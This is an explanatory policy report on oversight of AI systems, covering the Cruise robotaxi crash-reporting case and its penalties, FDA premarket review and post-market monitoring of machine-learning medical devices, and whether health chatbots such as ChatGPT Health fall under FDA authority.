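GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate whether Cruise's executives had misled regulators. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents, according to *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (Rogerson, 2024). Cruise filed Quinn Emanuel's *Report to the Boards of Directors of Cruise LLC* (2024) with the CPUC on January 25, 2024.

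The report largely supported Cruise's account of the video. It found that Cruise had intended to play the recording in full at each meeting with regulators, that connection problems sometimes prevented this, and that the company sent the video to the agencies in the following weeks. But nobody from Cruise told the regulators aloud that the car had dragged the woman. Fortune (2024) reported that staff preferred to let the "video speak for itself". The firm criticized this "passive, nontransparent approach" and said that Cruise had misunderstood what regulators need to know and when.

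Quinn Emanuel also said the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish that anyone at Cruise had intentionally misled regulators. Cruise apologized and said it had fallen "woefully short" of its own expectations, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*.

Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. That is hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding on intent. Cruise's admission probably deserves more weight than a report its own parent company commissioned, although companies sometimes settle to avoid a trial.

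### Suspension, fines and reporting duties

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, 22 days after the crash, according to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report. Cruise then halted driverless operations nationwide, although the DMV's authority covers only California, and recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, Newsday reported. Its chief executive and another co-founder resigned in November. In December the company announced 900 layoffs, about a quarter of its workforce, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

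The three financial penalties were small in comparison, totaling about $2.1 million. Cruise paid $112,500 to settle the CPUC's allegations that it had covered up the incident, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Its consent order with NHTSA, signed on September 26, 2024, almost a year after the crash, carried a $1.5 million civil penalty. The criminal settlement followed in November 2024 with a $500,000 fine.

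The criminal settlement was a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back a charge while the company meets certain conditions. For three years, Cruise had to cooperate with government investigations, run a safety compliance program and report annually to the U.S. Attorney's Office. If Cruise did not meet these conditions, prosecutors could proceed with the charge. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for sharing internal findings and for parting with the employees it had identified as responsible.

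Under the consent order, Cruise had to give NHTSA a plan for improving its crash reporting. It had already reviewed its earlier reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. For two years it also had to report, normally every 90 days, on:

- the number of vehicles it operated and the miles they drove, by zip code
- material updates to its driving software
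- known traffic violations by its vehicles, including ones for which police had issued no citation
- the metrics and thresholds it used to decide whether to expand or cut back its operations.

NHTSA's general crash order requires none of this. The metrics and thresholds are especially useful because they let an agency check whether a company follows its own safety standards. But NHTSA obtained them only from Cruise, and only after Cruise had filed deficient reports. Cruise never regained its driverless permit, and in February 2025 it announced that its robotaxi service would not return, which left little for the reports to cover.

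A suspension can stop the cars quickly because the DMV does not have to settle on a penalty or prove a crime first. California's current rules, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, let the DMV suspend a permit immediately if a company has misrepresented safety information or if its vehicles pose an imminent hazard. The company can request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the suspension stays in force in the meantime. For less urgent problems, such as a misleading data report, the DMV must normally give 30 days' notice.

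The DMV has rarely used this power. By June 2026 it had acted against only two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai. Pony.ai lost its driverless permit after a test car hit a road divider in October 2021. One reason may be that suspension is a severe penalty, as the negotiated fleet cut of August 2023 suggests. The 2026 rules let the DMV impose smaller restrictions, such as fewer cars, shorter hours or a return to safety drivers.

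### Relying on the company's own account

NHTSA could show that Cruise's written reports were incomplete because it had explicitly asked on its form what happened after the crash, and because it had the full video. If it had asked only for a description of the collision, Cruise could have argued that its answer was complete. Without the video, NHTSA might have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

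The new California rules let the DMV ask for video and sensor data after a crash. But the recorder required in every deployed vehicle only has to save data from the 30 seconds before a collision, and the Cruise car dragged the woman after the collision. The DMV can request later footage, but the vehicle may not have saved any.

Information from the police could be an independent check. Since July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance. But after a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car or gives it to a company representative, and the company has 72 hours from receipt to send it to the DMV. The California State Assembly paper points out that the police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so a company that failed to forward a notice might not be caught.

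## FDA review of medical devices that use machine learning

The FDA has nationwide power over medical devices similar to California's power over driverless cars. A company cannot lawfully sell most devices that use machine learning until the FDA authorizes them, and it must submit test results to get that authorization.

### What counts as a device

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article, including any component or accessory, that its maker intends for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. Products that work mainly through chemical action in the body, or that the body must metabolize, are not devices, and most of them are drugs.

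Whether software is a medical device depends largely on its intended use. An app that stores photographs of moles is not a device, but it becomes one if its maker advertises it as a way to detect melanoma. The FDA looks at the maker's claims and other evidence of what the product is for. Congress has excluded some software, including certain tools that let a doctor check the basis for a recommendation. Developers can find it hard to tell whether their software is a device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

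### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most class I devices, such as bandages, and some class II devices need no review before sale. Nearly all others go through one of three review routes.

| Route | Which devices | What the maker must show | Standard fee, fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly class II, with a similar device already on the market | The device is "substantially equivalent" to the earlier one | $26,067 |
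| De Novo classification | Low or moderate risk, with no similar device on the market | General rules and any special controls give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | $173,782 |
| Premarket approval | Class III, the highest risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical studies | $579,272 |

The maker pays the fee, with reductions for small businesses, and also pays for its own tests.

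In a 510(k) submission, the maker chooses an earlier device, called the "predicate", for comparison. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the maker must show that the differences do not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Software that uses AI can qualify even if its predicate does not use AI.

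The law does not require a clinical trial for every 510(k) submission. A manufacturer may be able to rely instead on laboratory tests or on running its software on stored patient records.

A De Novo decision creates a new device type that later makers can use as a predicate. The FDA can attach special controls, which are binding requirements for every device of that type and may include specific performance tests. In September 2026, for example, the agency published a classification for machine-learning software that sends notifications about heart conditions, according to *CDRH New* (2026), the news page of the FDA's device center.

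### What a maker submits

Suppose a company has developed software that flags possible collapsed lungs on chest X-rays so that a radiologist can look at those images first. FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, issued on January 7, 2025, is the most detailed official account of what the company should submit.

The FDA received 48 comments on the draft guidance, and some commenters questioned whether it should cover every kind of AI, according to Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance*. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finalizing it a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

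Even a final version would be non-binding, but a company that ignores the recommendations risks a delay while reviewers ask for the missing material.

Makers of many devices, including those automated with software, must test them under FDA quality rules. The rules require makers to validate the design, which means showing with objective evidence that the device meets users' needs and its intended use. Since February 2026, the rules have imposed this requirement mainly by incorporating an international standard, ISO 13485. AI developers often use "validation" to mean tuning a model during training, and the FDA asks companies to avoid that usage in submissions.

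#### Data sources and separation

The company should explain where the X-rays in its training and test data came from, when the hospitals took them, and how it chose which patients to include. The FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation. A company that relies on foreign data should explain how the patients and medical practice compare with those in the United States.

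Developers should have no access to the test data while building the model, and the test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. Otherwise the model can score well by learning something irrelevant. If one hospital treats most of the collapsed lungs and its scanner leaves a distinctive mark on every image, the model may learn to recognize the scanner. Testing the model on more images from that hospital would not expose the problem. The FDA gives a similar example, in which photographs of melanoma include a ruler.

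#### The reference standard

To score the software, the company needs a reference standard, which is the most accurate answer it can get for each X-ray. The company might ask three radiologists to read each image independently and take the majority view. The FDA wants to know how many clinicians took part, their qualifications, what information they had, how often they disagreed and how the company settled the disagreements. The clinicians should not see the software's output, because it could influence their answers.

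If the radiologists often disagree, the software's measured accuracy is less certain, because some of its apparent errors may be correct answers.

#### Performance, overall and by subgroup

A company should write its study protocol and statistical plan, including the result that would count as success, before it runs the test. The FDA does not want companies to adjust a model after seeing its test results. It also asks about any differences between the tested version and the version for sale.

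Results should cover the whole population and subgroups, generally including those defined by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, hospital and equipment brand. Software that finds 92% of collapsed lungs overall might find only 70% in images from portable scanners, which hospitals often use for their sickest patients.

Evidence of a model's accuracy may not be enough for software that helps clinicians make decisions. In a reader study, radiologists interpret images with and without the software so the company can measure whether the software improves their work. The FDA describes these studies as the usual main evidence for AI that assists decisions in medical imaging.

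#### Software documentation and labeling

The company should describe the model's architecture, inputs, training methods and decision thresholds in enough detail for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent. If the company started from a pre-trained model, it should specify the pre-training dataset and how it obtained the model. The FDA also recommends a risk management file and cybersecurity tests that include, at a minimum, penetration testing (trying to break in) and fuzz testing (feeding the software malformed inputs).

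The company also submits its proposed labeling to the FDA. The labeling should tell users that the device contains AI, what its output means, what data the company used to train and test it, how well it performed, and what its known limitations are. A pediatrician, for example, needs to know if the training data included very few children.

### How many patients a test needs

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom a test correctly identifies. Suppose the company expects its software to have a sensitivity of 90% and wants to estimate it to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The usual formula for the number of patients is:

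n = 1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 139

All 139 patients must have a collapsed lung, because sensitivity is measured only on patients who have the condition. If 5% of the patients who get a chest X-ray have the condition, the company would need about 2,780 consecutive patients to find 139 cases. It could save time by picking known cases from hospital archives, but those might be clearer than the cases the software would be used on in practice.

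Showing that a device's sensitivity exceeds a set goal can take more patients than estimating the sensitivity. The FDA generally does not accept a main analysis that ignores statistical uncertainty, so a company might have to show that the lower end of its confidence interval is above the goal. If the goal is 85% and the true sensitivity is 90%, a study with 139 cases has only about an even chance of success. For an 80% chance, the company would need roughly 360 cases, or about 7,200 consecutive patients.

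Estimating a device's performance for subgroups is harder still. If one ethnic group makes up 10% of the 139 cases, only about 14 cases come from that group, and the margin of error grows to about 16 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take 139 cases from that group, or about 27,800 consecutive patients. The FDA recommends a study large enough to be conclusive for a subgroup only if the company makes a specific claim about that subgroup. Otherwise it asks for "reasonable numbers" of patients.

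A company can also make its results look better by excluding difficult images. Suppose the software rejects 20 of 100 X-rays with collapsed lungs as too poor to read, and detects the collapse in 76 of the other 80. Its sensitivity is 95% on the images it accepts, but it finds only 76% of all the cases. The FDA recommends that companies report the share of images rejected and recalculate the results as if the software had failed on each of them.

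### Requests for additional information

If a reviewer finds a gap, the FDA can put the submission on hold and ask for additional information. For a 510(k), the company has up to 180 days to reply, and the agency treats the submission as withdrawn if the company misses that deadline. The agency aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting time on hold.

For instance, a reviewer might notice that every test image came from one brand of scanner. The company could then test its software on other brands, limit its claims to the brand it tested, or argue that the brand makes no difference.

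When the FDA asks a 510(k) applicant for evidence about a difference in technology, by statute it may request only what it needs to decide whether the devices are equivalent, and it must consider the least burdensome way of showing equivalence. A reviewer could not use a submission for X-ray software to study the company's other models.

Companies can also ask the FDA for feedback before they submit. The agency encourages this for new technologies and unusual study methods, because a company may struggle to collect missing data once its main study is over.

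### Updates under a predetermined change control plan

A device maker normally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement is inconvenient for machine learning because the maker may want to retrain its model often. In 2022 Congress authorized predetermined change control plans, which let a maker carry out the updates listed in the plan without a new submission. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

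A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The X-ray company might plan to retrain its model for two more brands of scanner. Its protocol would specify the new training data, a separate test set and a minimum sensitivity of, say, 88% on each brand. If the retrained model reached 91% on one brand and 84% on the other, the company could release the update only for the first, and only if the plan allowed it to treat the brands separately.

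The company cannot use the plan to turn the software into a different product. It would need a new submission for the software to detect lung cancer as well. The law also bars later applicants from using the updated version as a predicate. They must compare their devices with the version that the FDA reviewed, which prevents a series of unreviewed changes from becoming the new baseline.

Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA approves the test method and the pass mark for a device's updates in advance, but it does not normally review the results before the company releases each update. The company keeps the results in its records, where an FDA inspector can examine them later.

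### Monitoring after sale

A model can become less accurate after authorization even if nobody changes it, for example because a hospital buys new scanners or starts treating a different mix of patients. The FDA recommends that makers watch for such changes, but it generally does not require a monitoring plan in a 510(k) submission unless the special controls for that type of device call for one. The agency can, however, make monitoring a condition of premarket approval.

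Device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, so the agency receives incident data as well as testing data. But a missed diagnosis is harder to notice than a car crash. If the software fails to flag a collapsed lung and the radiologist finds it an hour later, the hospital may treat this as an ordinary delay and report nothing.

### The evidence behind authorized devices

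The FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its September 4, 2026 update, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Radiology accounts for 76% of them, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The agency compiles the list from public information, so the list may omit some devices.

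Almost all of these devices seem to have reached the market through 510(k) clearance. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the 691 devices the FDA had listed through 2023 and found that 668 (96.7%) had come through the 510(k) route, 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval.

The same study checked what the public documents reported about each device's evidence:

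- 323 devices (46.7%) had a reported sample size, with a median of 300.
- 31 devices (4.5%) had reported demographic characteristics.
- 305 devices had a reported method of data collection, and for 252 of them it was purely retrospective, meaning that the data already existed.
- 368 devices had a reported study type, and only six of them had a randomized trial.

A sample of 300 patients can be large enough or far too small, depending on how many have the disease. If half do, the company has 150 cases, which is enough for the 5-point margin in the example above, but if only 5% do, it has 15.

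*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public documents for every device listed through August 2024. Of 903 devices, 505 (56%) had a reported clinical performance study and 218 (24%) had none. For the other 180, the documents did not show whether there had been a study.

Both studies covered only public information, which may be much less than the FDA received. A company may have given the agency a full breakdown by age and sex but left it out of the public summary. The low figures are therefore strong evidence of poor public reporting but weaker evidence of poor testing.

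### Recalls

If weak evidence allows faulty devices to reach the market, devices with less testing should be recalled more often. A recall does not always remove a device from the market, since the maker may be able to correct the problem with a software update or new instructions.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found that 60 of them (6.3%) accounted for 182 recall events, most for diagnostic or measurement errors. Of these events, 43.4% occurred within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general.

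Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The study adjusted for medical specialty, period of clearance and whether the manufacturer was publicly traded. Publicly traded companies made about half the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Large companies may also have more devices in use and better systems for finding faults.

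A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link. It followed the 903 devices in the Windecker dataset until August 2024, by which time makers had recalled 43. The unadjusted recall rates were 2.6% for devices with a clinical study, 7.8% for those without one and 7.2% for those with missing information.

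This gap shrank considerably when the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had an estimated 39% higher hazard of recall, but the 95% credible interval ran from 16% lower to 252% higher, so the data are also compatible with no effect. For a typical radiology device with no other warning signs, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, again with wide uncertainty.

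The type of product mattered more. Makers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. A scanner with an AI feature can be recalled for a faulty cable, and a clinical study of its algorithm would not have prevented that.

Together, the two studies suggest that untested devices probably have more recalls, but neither shows that the lack of testing caused them. Because there were only 43 or 60 recalled devices to analyze, small differences in method can change the result considerably.

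### Whether clearance shows that a device helps patients

Critics object that even an accurate device may not help patients. Software can flag a collapsed lung in 30 seconds, but the patient benefits only if a doctor responds sooner and the earlier treatment improves the outcome. False alarms might also delay care for other patients.

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* criticizes the 510(k) route for not requiring companies to show that patients do better. It also argues that weak evidence can pass along a chain of predicates. A device cleared this year may have been compared with one from 2021, which was compared with one from 2016, and perhaps none of their makers ran a rigorous clinical study.

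The FDA has said that the devices on its list met the applicable requirements, including a "focused review" of overall safety and effectiveness, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*. The agency said this review considers whether the study population was diverse enough for the device's intended use. By this account, the FDA does look at evidence before clearing software, but the objection about patient outcomes still stands, because a device can meet the 510(k) standard without any evidence about them.

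Industry's main concern is delay. In October 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* warned that poorly calibrated rules could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. The comments responded to an FDA discussion paper on generative AI, but the concern applies to other AI devices too. The Chamber also accepted that rules could err "in either direction", so it was not simply arguing for less testing.

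The cost of outcome trials is an obstacle. A trial that counts deaths or days in hospital may need many thousands of patients and take years, by which time the company may have replaced the software. Such a trial would be excessive for a tool that only measures the size of an organ on a scan. The case for a trial is stronger when the software changes who gets treatment, or when doctors rely on its output without checking it.

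Lee and colleagues propose, as a compromise, that the FDA either require a prospective evaluation or issue clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirmatory data. The second option would get a device to patients sooner while keeping the agency's leverage over the company after launch.

The FDA has also considered reviewing less software before sale. According to its news page, on September 16, 2026, it published a notice about exempting from the 510(k) requirement certain radiology software that detects or diagnoses disease or alerts doctors to urgent cases. The collapsed-lung software would be in the last group. With an exemption, its maker would still have to validate the software and keep the records, but the FDA would not review the results before sale.

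### What the public sees

The FDA publishes a summary for most devices it authorizes. For premarket approval, it must release a detailed summary of the safety and effectiveness information behind its decision. A 510(k) applicant can write a summary for publication or promise to provide information to anyone who asks.

The FDA draft guidance would make these summaries more useful. It recommends that companies disclose the type of model, the size and sources of the training and test datasets, the demographics of the patients, how they kept the test data separate from the training data, and the statistical uncertainty of the results. A company could present these facts in a "model card", a short standardized description, but the FDA does not require one.

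Companies can leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and they must protect patients' identities, so the public does not normally see the full model description, the individual test records or the exchanges in which FDA reviewers questioned the evidence. Carey reported in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that when the agency added 211 devices to its list in July 2025, it released summaries but omitted most of what the companies had submitted.

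The list also covers only devices that the FDA has authorized, so a hospital that looks up software it is thinking of buying cannot learn from the list how many similar products failed the FDA's review, or why.

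## Health chatbots, general-purpose models and the limits of FDA authority

The FDA can demand test results before sale only if a product is a medical device. Someone with a persistent cough can describe it to ChatGPT and get a list of possible causes. But OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT as a device and has not had to show the FDA how often such answers are right. Whether the FDA should require this depends mainly on what OpenAI intends the product to do.

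### How the FDA proves intended use

FDA regulations define intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for a product's labeling. The agency can infer that intent from what the company says and how it designs and distributes the product. A disclaimer counts as evidence of intent but is not conclusive.

The fitness company Whoop described its wristband's blood pressure estimates as a wellness feature. In July 2025 the FDA sent Whoop a warning letter saying the feature was a medical device anyway, because estimating blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure.

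Consumers' behavior can also be evidence of intended use, but it is usually weak on its own. In *Action on Smoking and Health v. Harris* (1980), a federal appeals court upheld the FDA's refusal to regulate cigarettes as drugs. The court said that if a manufacturer makes no health claims, its intent can be inferred from consumers' behavior only when they use the product almost exclusively for a medical purpose. The case was about drugs, but the legal definition of a device uses the same "intended for use" wording.

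General-purpose models fit the intended-use test badly because they have so many uses. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers, says that uncertainty about the limits of a model's output can make it difficult to confirm the bounds of a device's intended use. Without those bounds, the agency may struggle to decide how risky the device is and which requirements apply.

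### The Cures Act exclusions

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including administrative software such as scheduling tools. The FDA does not typically regulate AI for such tasks (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025).

Another exclusion covers wellness software if its maker intends it to maintain or encourage a healthy lifestyle and it is unrelated to diagnosing, curing, mitigating, preventing or treating a disease. A chatbot that suggests a better bedtime routine qualifies, but if its maker also offers it as a way to check whether snoring is a sign of sleep apnea, that function does not.

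The exclusion for clinical decision support covers some software that advises health care professionals. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's history or a clinical guideline.
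3. It supports a health care professional, or gives one recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on the software.

Suppose a company sells hospitals a chatbot that reads a doctor's typed notes and suggests treatments, with links to the relevant guidelines. It could meet all four criteria. If the company adds a feature that interprets X-rays, that feature fails the first one.

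The fourth criterion is the hardest to apply to a general-purpose model. A doctor can check a recommendation against the guideline the chatbot cites, but cannot trace how the model produced it, and the model's written explanation may not reflect that process. A well-designed chatbot can probably pass if the "basis" means the medical evidence, but passing would be much harder if the doctor had to understand the model's own reasoning.

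### What the January 2026 guidance changed

The FDA revised its guidance on both wellness products and clinical decision support in January 2026. Under the revised decision support guidance, the FDA considers whether the software supports a professional's judgment or replaces it, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

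The main change concerned software that gives a single recommendation. Under its 2022 guidance, the FDA generally treated such software as a device, because it read the third criterion as covering a list of options but not a single one. It now applies enforcement discretion if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The software may still legally be a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements against its maker.

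For example, software might review the record of a patient with an underactive thyroid and recommend levothyroxine, the standard treatment. Under the old policy, the maker had a reason to add inferior alternatives just to produce a list, but the new policy removes that reason. The FDA cannot change the four criteria, but it could withdraw the new policy without an act of Congress.

The new wellness guidance also moved away from the position the FDA took against Whoop. A wristband that estimates blood pressure without piercing the skin can now count as a wellness product if, among other conditions, its maker does not offer the readings for diagnosis or treatment.

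The change on single recommendations does little for companies that make consumer chatbots. The exclusion for clinical decision support applies only to software for health care professionals, so a company cannot use it for a product that advises patients directly.

### Is ChatGPT Health a medical device?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Users can upload their health records, and OpenAI says the product will help them understand test results, prepare for appointments and explore wellness strategies. The company says it is "designed to support, not replace, medical care" and is not for diagnosis or treatment.

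The Cures Act exclusions cover only part of what ChatGPT Health does. Advice on sleep or exercise could fall under the wellness exclusion, but an explanation of an abnormal kidney test probably could not. The Act also excludes software that stores or displays test results, unless its maker intends it to interpret or analyze them. Helping users understand their results comes close to interpretation. OpenAI's position therefore rests mostly on the basic definition of a device and on its statement that it does not intend ChatGPT Health for diagnosis or treatment.

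Quincy Martin, a student fellow at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, and law student Alex Peile reject that position in *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, which the center published in May 2026. They point out that the FDA can judge a product's intended use by its design and what the company knows about its customers, as well as by its marketing. OpenAI knows that people routinely ask ChatGPT about their health, and some will use ChatGPT Health to avoid the cost of seeing a doctor. Martin and Peile argue that if OpenAI has not built in safeguards to stop users from seeking a diagnosis, the omission is a deliberate design choice and therefore evidence of intended use. A single function with a medical purpose would bring the product under the FDA's authority, even if its other functions only promote wellness.

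They also argue that health chatbots are riskier than older websites such as WebMD, because a chatbot tailors its answers to the user's own records, which makes them seem more reliable. False reassurance could delay treatment, especially for someone who can't easily afford a doctor.

There is a good case against their reading. OpenAI has expressly disclaimed diagnosis, and many people will use the product for other things, such as preparing questions for an appointment. Under the reasoning of the cigarette case, medical use by some customers does not prove what the company intends. The argument from missing safeguards is also too broad, because a search engine doesn't stop people from looking up their symptoms either, and few would call it a medical device.

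Even if ChatGPT Health is a device, the FDA may choose not to act. It has long applied enforcement discretion to software that uses a checklist of common symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. Martin and Peile say the FDA should be obligated to intervene, but in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an FDA decision not to take enforcement action.

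The FDA has a stronger case for treating ChatGPT Health as a device than for treating ordinary ChatGPT as one. OpenAI built the product around health records and promotes it as a way to understand test results, so the FDA could rely on the company's claims as well as on users' behavior. The most useful evidence would be how the product responds in practice. The disclaimer would be less credible if the chatbot regularly named a likely disease when users uploaded blood results than if it explained what each test measures and referred questions about diagnosis to a doctor.

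### What the FDA has said about general chatbots

Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, made the clearest statement in January 2026. He told Fox Business that companies whose software simply provides information could offer it without FDA regulation, citing ChatGPT and Google as examples. His remarks did not bind the agency, and by August it had an acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas. But the remarks suggest that the FDA had little interest in bringing a case over a general chatbot.

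The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee held public meetings in November 2024 and November 2025 on devices that use generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. The briefing for the first meeting said that foundation models, the FDA's usual term for general-purpose models that other companies build on, are not "generally intended for use as a device". It added that another company may adapt such a model into a product that is a device.

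The FDA does not seem to have taken enforcement action against ChatGPT Health or any other general chatbot. When the FDA announced a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026, its leaders spoke about medical devices and did not address general chatbots.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

FDA's device center released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on August 18, 2026, with 26 questions for the public. On its web page for the paper, FDA stresses that the document is not guidance, proposes no change in policy and sets no expectations for future submissions. The agency also declined to say whether the paper's ideas fit its existing legal authority or would need new legislation.

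The FDA's discussion paper applies only to software that is already a device. The FDA acknowledged that "some or all" of the current uses of generative AI in health care may fall outside the focus of its device oversight but did not say which, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The paper therefore leaves open whether ChatGPT Health is a device.

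#### A risk grid with two axes

The FDA suggests judging a function's risk by what it does and by how much harm could follow if someone relies on a wrong output. The first axis has four levels of activity, and the second runs from limited to severe consequences. This table gives examples of each:

| Activity | Lower-consequence example | Higher-consequence example |
|---|---|---|
| Gives non-directive information | Describes a mild rash | Estimates the risk of a future heart attack |
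| Directs action | Suggests a cream for the rash | Tells a patient with chest pain whether to go to the hospital |
| Takes action under a professional's supervision | Drafts an order for a routine repeat test | Drafts a change in insulin dose for a doctor to approve |
| Acts fully autonomously | Orders the routine test | Changes the insulin dose |

Software can move from one level to another during a conversation. A patient might ask a chatbot what causes chest pain, mention pain in the left arm, and be told that the symptoms don't sound urgent. The first answer is general information, but the last could keep the patient at home during a heart attack. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output can direct action even if it avoids words such as "should" or "recommend", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not change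 that.

The FDA also asks whether risk is higher when the user is a patient or a generalist rather than a specialist, because that person may be less able to spot a mistake. It is concerned about errors in both directions. A chatbot that sends too few people to the hospital delays care, while one that sends too many causes anxiety, wastes resources and may lose people's trust.

The grid does not yet specify what evidence a company needs. Covington points out that the FDA does not assign a level of testing to each part of the grid or explain how the grid relates to the three existing device classes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two-axis idea but wants objective criteria and worked examples, because otherwise two companies could place similar products in different parts of the grid. It also worries that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around the categories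 instead of reducing risk.

The Chamber opposes any presumption that tools for patients are riskier, and says the FDA should look at what happens between the output and the medical decision. That makes sense for a tool that prepares questions for an upcoming appointment, but less sense for one that people consult because they have no appointment, since no professional will see the answer before they act on it.

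#### Competency assessment

Software testers traditionally run a representative sample of inputs and compare the outputs with the right answers. The FDA doubts this is practical for generative AI, because users can type anything and the same question can produce different answers. It is considering a "competency-based" approach, loosely modeled on how medical schools and licensing bodies assess doctors.

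The assessment would have two parts. The first, benchmarking, would run the device through reusable tests of its clinical knowledge, analysis, communication and safety behavior. The company would set the scoring rules and pass marks in advance and choose the experts who judge the answers. For agentic systems, which can plan and carry out several steps by themselves, the tests could also cover whether they do so safely.

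The second part, clinical confirmation, would check whether the results hold up in realistic use. The options include:

- running the device on past questions from real patients
- "shadow deployment", in which the device works alongside clinicians but its output does not affect care
- conversations with people trained to act as patients
- having clinicians judge the device's handling of real cases
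- a prospective clinical study, which the FDA does not expect in every case.

The FDA would assess the finished device as users will encounter it, "and not the foundation model standing alone" (the paper, quoted in Eglovitch, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026). The same model can behave very differently in two products. One company might instruct it to refer every patient with chest pain to emergency care and let it quote only from approved guidelines, while another adds no such limits. Regulators would learn little about the second product from tests of the first, and even less about how the model behaves outside medicine.

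This kind of testing can easily miss rare errors. Suppose a symptom chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 1,000. A test of 300 conversations would have a 74% chance of finding no dangerous advice, and the company would need about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of finding even one example. If the public had 100,000 conversations a day with the chatbot, about 100 would contain dangerous advice.

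Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation specialist at a law firm, also expects sample sizes to be difficult. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes benchmarking and clinical confirmation as essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do. Lenz thinks the FDA skipped the earlier question of how a company should specify what a generative AI device must do, which matters because pass marks have to come from that specification.

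The Chamber objects to the word "competency", which it says could imply that a system has general, human-like ability. It would rather have companies test defined tasks, such as recognizing when a patient needs urgent care. Task-specific tests are easier to interpret, but they could miss failures on questions the maker did not expect users to ask. The Chamber's approach works best if the device reliably refuses to go beyond its defined tasks, and that refusal would also need testing.

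#### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA asks whether it could sometimes accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if monitoring is stronger afterward. A company might repeat its benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of conversations, or track signs of declining performance. Another AI system could do some of the monitoring, but the company would have to evaluate that system too.

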